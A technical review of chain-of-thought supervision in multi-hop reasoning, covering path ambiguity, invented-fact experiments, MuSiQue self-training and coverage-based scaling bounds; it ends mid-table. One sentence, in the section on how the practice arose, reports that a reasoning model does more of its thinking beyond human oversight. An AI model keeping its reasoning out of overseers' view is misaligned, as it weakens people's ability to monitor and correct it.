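# Chain-of-thought supervision in multi-hop reasoning, and whether single-hop steps remove path ambiguity

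## Written reasoning steps, hops and shared variables

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate reasoning steps that a language model writes before its final answer. Chain-of-thought supervision trains a model on targets that contain these steps as well as the answer. The method matters most for multi-hop problems, which need several inferences, each using the result of an earlier one. For example, finding the birthplace of a novel's author requires identifying the author and then looking up where that person was born.

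*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICLR) used artificial tasks to test whether a model that has written down an intermediate result, such as an author's name, then faces only an easy lookup. Written steps reduced the amount of training data the models needed, but a difficulty remained when one variable affected the answer by more than one route.

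### Prompting and supervision

Chain-of-thought prompting adds worked examples or an instruction to the prompt and does not change the model's weights. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. A standard prompt shows only the answer, 11, while a chain-of-thought prompt also shows that the 2 cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model is then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 after the standard prompt. After the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote out the steps and reached the correct answer, 9.

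Supervision changes a model's weights. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models on addition with two kinds of target. For 29 + 57, the direct target is the digits 8 and 6. The longer target gives the working first (9 plus 7 gives 6, carry 1; then 2 plus 5 plus 1 gives 8, carry 0) and ends with the same digits.

Chang and colleagues used even simpler targets, made of arbitrary numbered symbols instead of words or digits. If the input is symbols 5, 12 and 3, the direct target might be symbol 17. The chain-of-thought target would then be symbol 9, the result of combining 5 and 12, followed by symbol 17. It records the intermediate value without explaining the step.

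There are theoretical reasons to expect written reasoning steps to help. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) compares learners that see whole chains with learners that see only final answers, and scores both on the final answer alone. The number of examples needed can grow with the length of the chain when learners see only answers, in the worst case in proportion to it, but need not grow when they see the whole chain, provided the possible next-symbol rules form a class of limited richness (finite VC dimension). This result holds for some learning procedure, and a neural network trained in the usual way may do worse.

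### How the practice arose

Models were trained on written steps before they were prompted for them. Wei and colleagues credit Ling and colleagues (2017) with training models from scratch on natural-language solutions, and Cobbe and colleagues (2021) with fine-tuning an existing model on them. Nye and colleagues called the space where a model writes its working a "scratchpad". They trained models on sums of up to eight digits. On sums of nine and ten digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while models with one improved as they grew larger. Models trained with scratchpads and then retrained to answer directly did not do significantly better than models trained to answer directly from the start. Part of the gain therefore depends on the model writing the steps when it answers, and not only on the extra information in the training targets.

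Early in 2022, Wei and colleagues got a similar improvement by putting eight worked examples in a prompt. The improvement appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters or more, and it was largest on complicated problems. On single-step problems, the effect was very small or negative. In two control experiments, replacing the steps with a row of dots or placing the reasoning after the answer worked about as well as having no steps, so the improvement evidently did not come from extra length alone.

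In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) then dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step" before the answer. This raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%.

Some authors still distinguish scratchpads from chains of thought. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses "scratchpad" only for a workspace that stores earlier results for later steps to reuse. The distinction matters little for short symbolic tasks, because both put the intermediate value in the text, where later steps can use it.

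Developers now routinely train reasoning models to write long chains of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company uses reinforcement learning to train such models to produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond. This differs from supervision in the sense used here, because reinforcement learning rewards what a model produces and needs no correct text for each step. A written chain also may not contain all of a model's reasoning. Semafor's *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) reported that Astra does more of its thinking beyond human oversight.

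### Hops and computation graphs

A hop is one application of a function or fact whose result a later step may use. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) formalizes this for facts by treating a relation such as "author of" as a function that takes one entity and returns another. A k-hop fact applies k such functions in a row, and the entities in between are called "bridge entities". In the birthplace question, the author is the bridge entity.

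The meaning of "hop" varies between papers. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) counts one hop for each distinct document a model consults, however much information it takes from that document. If a single article gives both the author and the birthplace, the question has one hop by that count and two by the definition above.

A computation graph shows which values depend on which. In *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), each value is a node, arrows run to it from the values that a function needs to compute it, and the arrows never form a loop. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) uses much the same definition and evaluates the nodes in an order that puts each value after everything it depends on. Dziri and colleagues describe a scratchpad as the graph written out in such an order.

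The two-hop task of Chang and colleagues has three inputs and one output:

t = f2(f1(x1, x2), x3)

Arrows from x1 and x2 meet at the intermediate value b = f1(x1, x2), and arrows from b and x3 meet at the answer t. The graph is a tree because each value feeds exactly one later computation. The birthplace question fits this shape if x1 is the novel, x2 the relation "author of", b the author and x3 the relation "birthplace of". In the experiments, though, f1 and f2 are lookup tables filled at random, so knowing one entry doesn't help predict another. Many of the experiments use 50 symbols, which gives each table 2,500 entries.

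The non-tree task uses x2 twice:

t = f2(f1(x1, x2), x2, x3)

Its graph has one more arrow, from x2 straight to the answer. That makes x2 a shared variable, meaning one that two or more later computations use. For example, suppose a product (x1) and a country (x2) determine a unit price (b), and the total bill depends on the unit price, the quantity (x3) and the country's sales tax. Two products both cost 10 before tax, one in a country with a 5% tax and the other in a country with a 20% tax. Three units then cost 31.50 in the first country and 36 in the second, although the intermediate value b is the same.

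In the two-hop task, any two pairs (x1, x2) that give the same b are interchangeable for the rest of the computation, but in the non-tree task they are guaranteed to be interchangeable only if they also have the same x2. Chang and colleagues use the term "path ambiguity" for the difficulty that arises when one variable influences the output through more than one computational route.

Chang and colleagues interpret chain-of-thought supervision as "flattening" a multi-hop structure into a sequence of single-hop tasks. In the two-hop task, the second step looks like an ordinary single-hop problem once b = f1(x1, x2) is written down. Its state, meaning everything the model must read to produce the next step correctly, consists of b and x3. In the non-tree task, the state is b, x2 and x3. All three are still visible in the text, and the step still applies one function once, so by definition it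 is also a single hop.

The definition doesn't settle whether a network will learn the step as a single hop. The text before the answer also contains x1, and the network must learn from examples that x1 no longer matters once b is known, while x2 still does. In the experiments, accuracy remained lower on the non-tree task than on the two-hop task even with b written out.

The comparison changes more than the sharing, because the extra arrow also gives f2 a third argument. With 50 symbols, its table grows from 2,500 entries to 125,000. Reuse is hard to isolate in general. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) includes a tree and a graph with reuse that have the same number of active inputs, functions and inputs per function. The two still differ in depth, connections and how the output is read off, and the paper cautions that comparing them does not isolate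 reuse.

### Three senses of "path"

The "path" in "path ambiguity" is a route by which a variable reaches the output of a computation. In the non-tree task, x2 has two paths, one through b and one direct. The computation always uses both, so the model does not have to choose between them.

In route-finding problems, the answer is a path. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, give a model a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a central node, and ask for the nodes between the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. This graph is part of the question and is separate from the computation graph, which records how a solver gets from the question to the answer.

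"Path" can also mean one complete solution. Kojima and colleagues call the text a model writes before its answer a "reasoning path", and many problems allow more than one. Hanneke and colleagues mention theorems with several valid proofs, although their own model assumes a single correct output. The non-tree task does not have this kind of ambiguity, because each input has exactly one correct b and one correct t.

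### In-domain tests and teacher forcing

An in-domain test uses items whose individual steps all occurred in training but whose combination did not. To build one, Chang and colleagues marked 70% of the entries in each table as "seen", listed every combination that uses only seen entries, and drew the training examples from that list. The test consists of 2,000 other combinations from the list. High accuracy means the model can combine familiar steps in new ways.

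Another 2,000 items each include at least one step that never occurred in training. Because the tables are random, a model can only guess the missing entry and has about a 1 in 50 chance of being right. In the two-hop task, accuracy on these items stayed at that level throughout training. These items serve as a control, because a higher score would suggest that the task contained an unintended regularity.

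Other experiments define "out of domain" differently. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) trains models on a mixture of single facts and facts deduced from them, then tests deductions left out of training, both inside and outside the training distribution. Nye and colleagues held back longer sums, and Dziri and colleagues held back problems with wider or deeper computation graphs. A ten-digit sum repeats the same digit-by-digit steps as an eight-digit one, so failing at it differs from failing to guess a random entry, although "out of domain" is used for both.

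Models are usually trained on written chains by teacher forcing, which Yang, Srebro and Li trace to Williams and Zipser (1989) in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026). During training, the model predicts each step from the inputs and the correct earlier steps. For the target b, t, it learns to predict b from the inputs, then t from the inputs and the correct b, even where its own b would have been wrong. At test time, it has to predict t from the inputs and whatever b it wrote.

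*Looking Beyond the Next Token* (2025) describes how this mismatch, known as exposure bias, can cause errors to compound. Bachmann and Nagarajan calculate that with an error rate of 1% per token, a 200-token text has an 86% chance of containing at least one mistake. With an error rate of 1% per step, a two-step chain goes wrong only about 2% of the time. A model that does badly on a two-step task is therefore more likely to have never learned one of the steps than to be suffering from compounding errors.

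Whether teacher forcing can itself cause such a failure depends on whether one counts only the examples needed or also the difficulty of finding a model that fits them. Yang and colleagues proved that, for a simplified form of the transformer (the network design behind most language models), no other way of learning from written chains needs substantially fewer examples than teacher forcing in the worst case. Their result covers any transformer that fits every step of the training chains, but they don't address how to find one. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that finding one is the difficulty in tasks that require looking ahead, such as their star-shaped graph, because the correct earlier steps make later ones so easy to predict that the model never learns the hard choice at the start.

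## Questions that join two or more facts

Suppose a model has learned that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. To say where Russ's spouse was born, the model needs both facts, and Hay is the bridge entity, which links them. A model that answers directly must identify Hay and find Hay's birthplace without writing any intermediate steps, which researchers call latent reasoning.

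This question, like the one about the novel's author, has no shared variable, so such questions show what written steps achieve when there is no path ambiguity.

### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Press and colleagues proposed the compositionality gap to separate failing to combine facts from not knowing them. Among two-hop questions for which a model answers both underlying single-hop questions correctly, the gap is the share it still gets wrong. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports that Press and colleagues found a significant gap in several models. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (Yao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap as persisting regardless of model size.

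The measure can understate the difficulty, because a correct direct answer may come from memory. A model asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may have been trained on a sentence linking the song to Yoko Ono, so it would not need to combine two facts. Balesni and colleagues found that leading models answered two-hop questions about real people and places more accurately with written steps than without. The difference seemed to shrink as models grew, but the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from memorization.

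In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three small open-weight models from the Qwen3.5 family on MuSiQue, a set of 2- to 4-hop questions that come with text passages and a list of sub-questions. After brief training on single-hop questions, each model either answered the full question at once or answered the sub-questions in order, with each answer filled into the next sub-question.

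| Parameters | 2 hops, direct | 2 hops, in steps | 3 hops, direct | 3 hops, in steps | 4 hops, direct | 4 hops, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 22.4% | 50.5% | 24.0% | 48.9% | 21.4% | 36.8% |
| 4 billion | 34.0% | 60.5% | 32.7% | 58.6% | 31.8% | 44.3% |
| 9 billion | 43.1% | 63.4% | 39.2% | 55.7% | 38.3% | 43.9% |

Working in steps added 20 to 28 percentage points on two-hop questions but only 6 to 15 on four-hop questions, which have more intermediate answers to get wrong. The models were given the correct sub-questions, whereas a model writing its own chain of thought has to work out what to ask. They were also given the facts, so the test measures reading and combining more than recall. The percentages cover all questions, including those where a model failed on a single hop, so they are not compositionality gaps in the strict sense.

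### Facts learned in separate documents

Balesni and colleagues invented the facts so that the models could not have already memorized the answers. They made 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. To give the models practice in combining facts, the training data for 450 triplets included both single facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with the intermediate step written out. For the other 243, the models saw only the single facts, in separate documents, and were tested on the two-hop questions. With 30 paraphrases of every question, the training set had 68,580 items.

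The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts and did well on the unseen two-hop questions when they wrote the steps. When they answered directly, their accuracy stayed at chance. Accuracy can hide partial learning, so the researchers also checked the probabilities the two open-weight models gave to possible answers. The correct city was about as probable as a city taken at random from the other test answers.

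One possible cause is the order in which a model stores its facts. A transformer passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers, so if Hay's birthplace is stored in an early layer and Hay's name emerges only in a later one, the model cannot go back. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, they would be in a usable order about half the time, which should give an accuracy of about 50%. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order in Llama by training the first facts into its lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but direct answers stayed close to chance. In another experiment, they added a training objective that pushed an intermediate layer to represent the bridge entity. Llama learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

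Accuracy on direct answers did rise above zero when both facts appeared in the same training document, and when the prompt contained them among ten unrelated triplets. The first result may not show two-hop reasoning, because a document that mentions Russ and later the city Showing teaches a model to predict the city directly from the person. In the second case, the model can read both facts from the prompt, so it does not have to retrieve them from its weights.

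Better evidence of latent reasoning comes from questions that combine one invented fact with one real fact. In one case, Llama learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name the language's creator. Across 17 sets of such facts, it correctly answered more than 99% of the questions about the invented facts and about 65% of those about the real ones. Without written steps, it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, which is well above chance. If errors on the two facts were independent, a model that always combined them correctly would have scored about 65%.

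Balesni and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from the bridge entity's two roles. Learning who Russ married trains the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning where Hay was born trains it to receive "Hay" as an input. To answer directly, the model must use one internal representation for both, and a representation suited to producing a name may be unsuitable for looking up a fact. If the model writes the name first, it avoids this problem because it then reads "Hay" as ordinary input. They offer this explanation as speculation, and do not explain why a model can combine an invented fact with a real one but not two invented ones.

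### Success depends on the second fact

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that may explain the difference. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented symbols. Each entity had 20 relations, and each relation led to a randomly chosen entity. The model saw every fact on its own in training, but only some facts were also used in two-hop training questions. Those facts can be called "practised" and the rest "isolated". The researchers then tested the model on new two-hop questions without written steps.

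| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect, after long training |
| Isolated | Practised | Partial improvement, later in training |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance |

Zhang and colleagues describe the model as reliable whenever the second fact is practised, but their training curves show only a partial improvement when the first fact is isolated. The failure is clearer when the second fact is isolated, because accuracy then stayed near chance no matter how long training continued.

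To find the cause, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at a given layer into the word the model would produce if processing stopped there. By the fifth layer, the state already encoded the bridge entity. They then replaced this state with one for the same entity from a different single-fact question. Early in training, the replacement usually made the answer wrong. Later it usually did not, which means the model had come to represent an entity the same way across questions. Replacements from practised facts began to preserve the answer as accuracy rose on questions made entirely of practised facts. Those from isolated facts did so later, as accuracy rose on questions with an isolated first fact.

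The first hop therefore works for both kinds of fact, so the failure must come from the second hop. On a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output word, whereas on a two-hop question the lower layers find the bridge entity and the upper layers must perform another lookup. Two-hop training gives the upper layers practice at looking up some facts, but never the isolated ones. A further test supports this account. On single-fact questions, a linear formula predicted the final layer almost perfectly from the fifth layer, but it did much worse on two-hop questions, where more work remained after the fifth layer.

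Two repairs also fit the explanation. In the first, the researchers trained the upper layers further on the isolated facts, presented as internal states instead of symbols, without any two-hop questions. Accuracy on the failing combinations rose substantially. In the second, they made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four and passed each input through the model twice. The model then succeeded on all four kinds of question. Written steps have a similar effect because the lower layers, which have learned the isolated fact, process the bridge entity again once it appears in the text.

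The same account fits the results of Balesni and colleagues. In their 243 test triplets, both facts were isolated, and direct answers failed. During its original training, Llama had learned who created Scala, from text that may well have combined that fact with others. This would make it a practised second fact, and direct answers that relied on it sometimes succeeded. The match is only suggestive, because nobody has checked how often Llama's training text combined such facts.

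### Training on the written bridge entity

Yao and colleagues tested chain-of-thought supervision on almost the same kind of data. They used 2,000 entities with 20 relations each, or 40,000 single facts. All were available in training, but only 95% of them, the practised facts, could also appear in two-hop training questions. The other 5% were isolated. In the main comparison, there were 7.2 two-hop training questions for every practised fact. One model learned to give only the final entity, and another to write the bridge entity first.

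The model without written steps learned to answer new combinations of practised facts, but only long after it had fitted its training data. It never correctly answered combinations of two isolated facts, even after millions of training steps. The model with written steps was nearly perfect on practised facts after about 4,000 training steps and also improved greatly on isolated ones. A smaller, two-layer version trained with written steps reached 100% accuracy on new combinations of practised facts and 99.4% on combinations of isolated facts.

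Yao and colleagues also describe the isolated combinations as new in that pairs of relations, such as "spouse" followed by "birthplace", never occurred together in training. Separating the facts guarantees that no isolated fact was used in a two-hop training question, which is the condition under which direct answers fail. It does not guarantee that the relation pairs are new, because two different facts can involve the same relation.

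The researchers then looked for the circuit that produces the answers, the internal states on which the output depends. They replaced one state at a time with the corresponding state from an altered question and discarded any whose replacement made no difference. The remaining states formed two stages. In the first, given the input "Russ, spouse, birthplace", a middle layer forms a representation of Hay, and the layers above carry it to the output. The model writes "Hay", and the text becomes "Russ, spouse, birthplace, Hay". In the second, the same layers compute "Showing" from "birthplace" and "Hay", and "Russ" and "spouse" no longer affect the result.

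Ignoring the earlier symbols does no harm here, but a circuit of this kind would lose information it needed if the birthplace lookup also depended on Russ.

Yao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why written steps should help with isolated facts. They derive an upper bound on the generalization error, which is the difference between a model's error on test items and on training items:

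error² ≤ (2R²α / N) × (D1 + D2)

Here N is the number of training examples, α is the share of test items that are combinations of isolated facts, and R is a constant that reflects how much the loss varies. D1 measures how much the test and training data differ in which bridge entity follows from a question. D2 measures how much they differ in which answer follows from the question and the bridge entity together. Both can be close to zero when the model has learned each step, even if it has never seen the steps combined. The bound assumes that the model has already mastered the practised combinations. A small bound guarantees a small error, but a large one does not prove that a model trained without written steps must fail; the evidence for that failure comes from experiments.

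The benefit depends on the steps being correct. When 5% of the two-hop training examples had a wrong final answer, accuracy on isolated combinations was still 97.8%. When 5% had a wrong bridge entity instead, accuracy fell to 51.3%. At 20%, accuracy was 77.6% with wrong final answers and 7.5% with wrong bridge entities. The researchers traced one case in which the model repeated a single wrong bridge entity from training in its answer to a different question that started from the same fact. The model still answered nearly all single-fact questions correctly, so within a chain it made mistakes about facts it knew on their own.

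After training on two-hop chains, the model also failed on three-hop questions, although it could handle the same material when the researchers split each question into two overlapping two-hop questions. After they added three-hop examples to the training data, accuracy rose above 90% on both practised and isolated combinations. A model may thus know every step of a chain but fail to reach the end if all its training chains were shorter.

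### Fragments and complete chains

A worked example in the prompt can supply the missing pattern. In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) trained small transformers only on short fragments of chains and tested them on complete ones. The chains link letters that stand for numbers. If B is always A plus 1 and C is always B plus 2, then A = 100 leads to B = 101 and C = 103. The training texts also had unrelated letters mixed in with the fragments.

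Yin and Wang define the relative knowledge ratio as M/N, where M is the number of linked letters in a training fragment and N is the number in the complete test chain. Three-letter fragments and a ten-letter test chain give a ratio of 0.3. In experiments with chains of 5, 10 and 15 letters and fragments of 2 to 6, performance improved markedly once the ratio reached about 0.3. The models also needed at least two layers and two attention heads, the components that let a transformer draw on earlier parts of the text.

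These successes required a prompt that included a complete chain worked out with other numbers. Without such an example, the models could calculate a letter's value from the correct preceding steps, but they almost never produced the letters in the right order. One example was usually enough, and adding more either did not help or slightly reduced performance. The models therefore took the order of the steps from the prompt and applied a rule for each step that they had learned in training.

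For the same reason, a ratio above 0.3 does not guarantee success. The two-hop chains of Yao and colleagues contain three entities and their three-hop chains contain four, which would be a ratio of 0.75. Their model still failed when its prompt had no worked three-hop example. The tasks also differ in other ways, and the threshold may not carry over from tasks with letters and sums to tasks with facts.

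### MuSiQue and composed answers

Questions in ordinary language may also have shortcuts that let a model skip some of the hops they appear to need. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, cite a question from an earlier dataset that asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The supplied passages mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can find the answer without identifying who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

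If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all k steps right with probability p^k. With p = 0.8 and four steps, this is about 0.41. If the model can guess the final answer correctly more often than that without the earlier answers, it does better by taking the shortcut.

Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue from single-hop questions to make it harder to guess an answer without combining facts. They joined two questions when the answer to one appeared in the other. They then removed that answer from the second question and discarded the pair if a trained model could still find the final answer in the passages. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed this filter. The dataset has 24,814 questions of two to four hops, each with 20 paragraphs, many of them distractors.

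MuSiQue's questions have six shapes. Three are chains of two, three or four steps. In the other three, a step combines answers from separate chains. One example asks when the people who captured Malakoff came to the region where Philipsburg is located. Two steps lead from Philipsburg to the Caribbean, another leads from Malakoff to the French, and the last step uses both results. In the example that Trivedi and colleagues give for each shape, each intermediate answer is used in exactly one later step, so MuSiQue does not test the kind of path ambiguity found in the non-tree task.

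Most of the questions are plain chains that do not branch. *ConRAG* (Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,252 plain chains with two hops, 568 with three and 246 with four in the validation set of 2,417 questions. In the other 351 questions, separate chains join.

Shin and colleagues used MuSiQue to test whether a model can improve by training on its own answers. They first trained each Qwen3.5 model on 1,024 single-hop questions with correct answers. They then ran three rounds of training on 512 questions each, with two-hop questions in the first round, three-hop in the second and four-hop in the third. In the compositional version, the model answered the sub-questions in order, and its last answer became the training label for the full question. In the direct version, the model answered the full question at once and trained on that answer. Simple filters rejected answers that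 were too long or did not occur in the text, but the answers were not checked for correctness.

The labels contained only final answers, and the models also answered directly in the test. Both versions therefore count as direct training in this report, and the intermediate results served only to produce better labels. In the first round, 65.2% of the 9-billion-parameter model's labels were correct in the compositional version and 53.2% in the direct version. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the figures were 44.8% and 28.9%.

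The compositional version improved all three models. The largest model's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 59.2% on two-hop questions, 39.2% to 50.3% on three-hop and 38.3% to 51.5% on four-hop. The smallest gained 8 to 11 points. Four-hop accuracy rose during the first two rounds, before the models had trained on any four-hop questions. Averaged over question lengths, the compositional version ended 11 to 17 points ahead of the direct one. This implies that direct self-training left the smallest and largest models a few points below where they started.

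On four-hop questions, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 51.5% when answering directly after training, compared with 43.9% when working through the sub-questions before training. This is consistent with the failures of direct answers on invented facts, because here the passages in the prompt contained the facts. Balesni and colleagues also found that models could combine facts directly in that setting.

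In the four-hop round, 36.8% of the largest model's compositional labels were correct even though at least one intermediate answer differed from the official one. Some of these differences may only be in wording, since the comparison accepted just one form of each intermediate answer. The model also saw the original question and all the passages at the last step, so it could sometimes recover from an earlier mistake.

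Shin and colleagues report accuracy by number of hops but not by how the hops connect, although 313 of their 1,536 multi-hop training questions required joining separate lines of inquiry. Breaking accuracy down by connection type could show whether joining two lines is harder than following one.

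## How much data written steps save on chains of random lookup tables

With invented facts, written steps turned failure into near-perfect accuracy, but those experiments did not measure how the saving changes as a task grows. Chang and colleagues did measure it, using tasks built from lookup tables. For each task and each number of symbols, they looked for the smallest training set that let a model answer new combinations. Three of their tasks are trees, with no shared variable:

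- 2-hop: t = f2(f1(x1, x2), x3)
- Parallel 2-hop: t = f3(f1(x1, x2), f2(x3, x4))
- 3-hop: t = f3(f2(f1(x1, x2), x3), x4)

The parallel task computes two intermediate values separately and then joins them. The 3-hop task computes them one after the other.

### Tables without patterns

Because the tables are random, a model can't use regularities in them to answer a new combination without combining familiar steps. In contrast, a model that has learned addition can answer 29 + 57 without having seen that sum by using the fact that it equals 57 + 29. Each step also has its own table, so practice with one table does not help with another.

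With 50 symbols, each table has 1,750 entries marked as seen (70%), which allow about 61,000 usable combinations in the 2-hop task. In direct training, the examples never show an entry of f1 by itself or identify the intermediate value.

The main model has 8 layers and 96 million parameters, and it uses the design of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Its training started from random weights.

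Chang and colleagues consider a training set large enough if the model reaches 99% accuracy on the in-domain test within 100 epochs (passes through the training set) of reaching 99% on the training data. They start counting epochs at that point because larger sets take longer to fit. They confirmed that 75% of each reported amount was too little, so the true threshold lies between 75% and 100% of that amount.

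The 2-hop task with 50 symbols consists of two table lookups, but accuracy didn't jump from failure to complete success until about 20,000 examples, a third of all usable combinations.

### Functional equivalence and k-coverage

To explain why direct training needs so much data, Chang and colleagues ask what a model could infer from inputs and answers alone. Suppose the pairs (1, 4), (2, 3) and (5, 1) all lead to the same intermediate value, which the training data do not show. The data contain seven examples with these pairs, and the table gives their answers:

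| First two inputs | x3 = 1 | x3 = 2 | x3 = 3 | x3 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 3 | 8 | not seen | not seen |
| (2, 3) | 3 | 8 | 5 | not seen |
| (5, 1) | not seen | not seen | 5 | 2 |

The pairs (1, 4) and (2, 3) both occur with x3 = 1 and with x3 = 2, and for each value of x3, both pairs give the same answer. A model that treats them as interchangeable can answer (1, 4, 3) by replacing (1, 4) with (2, 3), because (2, 3, 3) appears in the training data with the answer 5.

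The input (1, 4, 4) is harder. Neither (1, 4) nor (2, 3) occurs with x3 = 4, but (5, 1) does. The pairs (2, 3) and (5, 1) share only one context, x3 = 3. If one shared context is enough evidence, the model can swap (1, 4) for (2, 3), then (2, 3) for (5, 1), and answer 2. If it needs two, it can't make the second swap, and the data do not determine the answer.

Two fragments of an input are functionally equivalent if swapping one for the other leaves the output unchanged in every context. Training doesn't expose a model to every context, so Chang and colleagues also define equivalence relative to a training set. Two fragments are functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training set and give the same answer in all of them. The k-coverage of a training set contains every input that can be reached from a training example by a chain of such swaps. In the example above,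 (1, 4, 3) is in the 2-coverage, while (1, 4, 4) is only in the 1-coverage.

Chang and colleagues call generalization within this coverage "pattern matching". Coverage depends only on the data, so one can use it to predict, before training, which test items a pattern-matching model can answer. It is also a stricter criterion than the usual one for in-domain tests, because an item can consist entirely of familiar steps and still have little evidence connecting it to the training data. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) makes the related proposal that a combination of steps should count as unseen only if its overall effect differs from that of every combination in training.

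### Accuracy rises with the number of shared contexts

Chang and colleagues tested the prediction on the 2-hop task with 50 symbols and 10,000 training examples. They sorted the in-domain test items by the largest k for which each was still covered and tracked the model's accuracy on each group for 50,000 epochs. Accuracy rose with k. The model learned the items with the most evidence much sooner than those with the least, which improved late and still lagged after very long training. Accuracy stayed at chance on items outside the coverage.

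At 5,000 examples, the 1-coverage already contains every in-domain test item, but the model needed about four times as many examples to meet the researchers' criterion. One shared context was therefore not enough in practice.

A rough count suggests why a single agreement is weak evidence that two pairs have the same intermediate value. With 50 symbols, a given pair (x1, x2) has about 35 usable counterparts with the same intermediate value and about 1,700 with a different one. Suppose it shares exactly one context with each of them. Pairs with different intermediate values give the same answer by chance about once in 50 times, so there would be about 34 false matches, nearly as many as the genuine ones. If it shared two contexts with each counterpart and had to agree in both, fewer than one false match would remain.

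The model's internal states also varied with the evidence. For each layer and position, Chang and colleagues compared the average cosine similarity of internal vectors between inputs that share an intermediate value and between inputs that do not. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The gap between the two averages was at most 0.28 for items covered only at k below 3, 0.43 at k = 3 and 0.50 above that. It was zero for items outside the coverage. When the researchers replaced the clustered states with states from an input with a different intermediate value, the answer changed accordingly, which shows that the model uses these clusters.

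However, the clusters don't necessarily resemble the symbol for the intermediate value. The logit lens revealed the bridge entity in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but it didn't reveal the intermediate value in this model, even though the model answered correctly. It did in a second experiment, in which the researchers used the same table for both steps and added all 2,500 single lookups to the training data. Those lookups require the model to output the intermediate value, as written steps do. A failed logit-lens test is therefore poor evidence that a model skips the intermediate step.

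### The scaling theorem

Call the number of symbols n and the number of training examples N. Chang and colleagues proved that a learner that answers correctly throughout the k-coverage will, with high probability, reach perfect in-domain accuracy on the 2-hop task once N is at least about

n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

up to logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 for k = 1, 2.25 for k = 2 and 2.33 for k = 3, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. For k of 2 or more, they also proved a matching lower bound. On some 2-hop tasks, a learner with fewer examples than this (but more than about n²) will almost certainly fall short of perfect accuracy.

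A short count gives the same exponent. There are n³ possible inputs, so the training set contains a given fragment (x1, x2) together with a given context x3 with probability of about p = N/n³. It contains two given fragments with that same context with probability p². Since there are n contexts, two fragments share on average about

n × p² = N²/n⁵

of them. When this number is small, the probability that they share at least k contexts is roughly its k-th power, leaving out constants.

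The table f1 distributes n² fragments over n intermediate values, so each fragment has about n others with the same value. To be of use, at least one of them must share k contexts with it. The expected number of such partners reaches 1 when

n × (N²/n⁵)^k = 1

and solving for N gives n^(2.5 − 0.5/k).

Chang and colleagues treat the fragments with the same intermediate value as points in a random graph, with a line between any two that share k contexts. Fragments that each have a partner could still form separate groups, but mathematicians had already shown that once every point in a graph of this kind has a line to another, the whole graph is almost certainly connected. The logarithmic factors come from making sure that every fragment has a partner.

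The lines in this graph are not independent, because a fragment that occurs in many contexts is more likely to have a line to each other fragment. *The Coverage Principle* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, derived the exponent by treating the lines as independent. The ICLR version has a proof that does not use this approximation.

The count also helps explain why accuracy jumps suddenly, since doubling the number of examples quadruples the number of shared contexts. In the experiment with 50 symbols, two fragments with the same intermediate value share about 0.9 contexts on average at 10,000 examples and about 3.7 at 20,000, where the model reaches full accuracy.

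Written steps make this search for partners unnecessary. Each training example states the intermediate value, so the model can learn (1, 4) and (2, 3) as two table entries with the same value. Each table has about n² entries, and the model needs to see each one often enough to learn it. One example shows an entry from every table in the chain, so the required data should grow roughly as n² for any number of hops. For the 2-hop task, that lowers the exponent by at most 0.5.

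### Measured exponents

Chang and colleagues varied the number of symbols from 50 to 200 and plotted the required data against it on logarithmic scales. The points lay close to straight lines, whose slopes are the exponents:

| Task | Training | Exponent | Doubling the symbols multiplies the data by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-hop | Direct | 2.26 | 4.8 |
| Parallel 2-hop | Direct | 2.43 | 5.4 |
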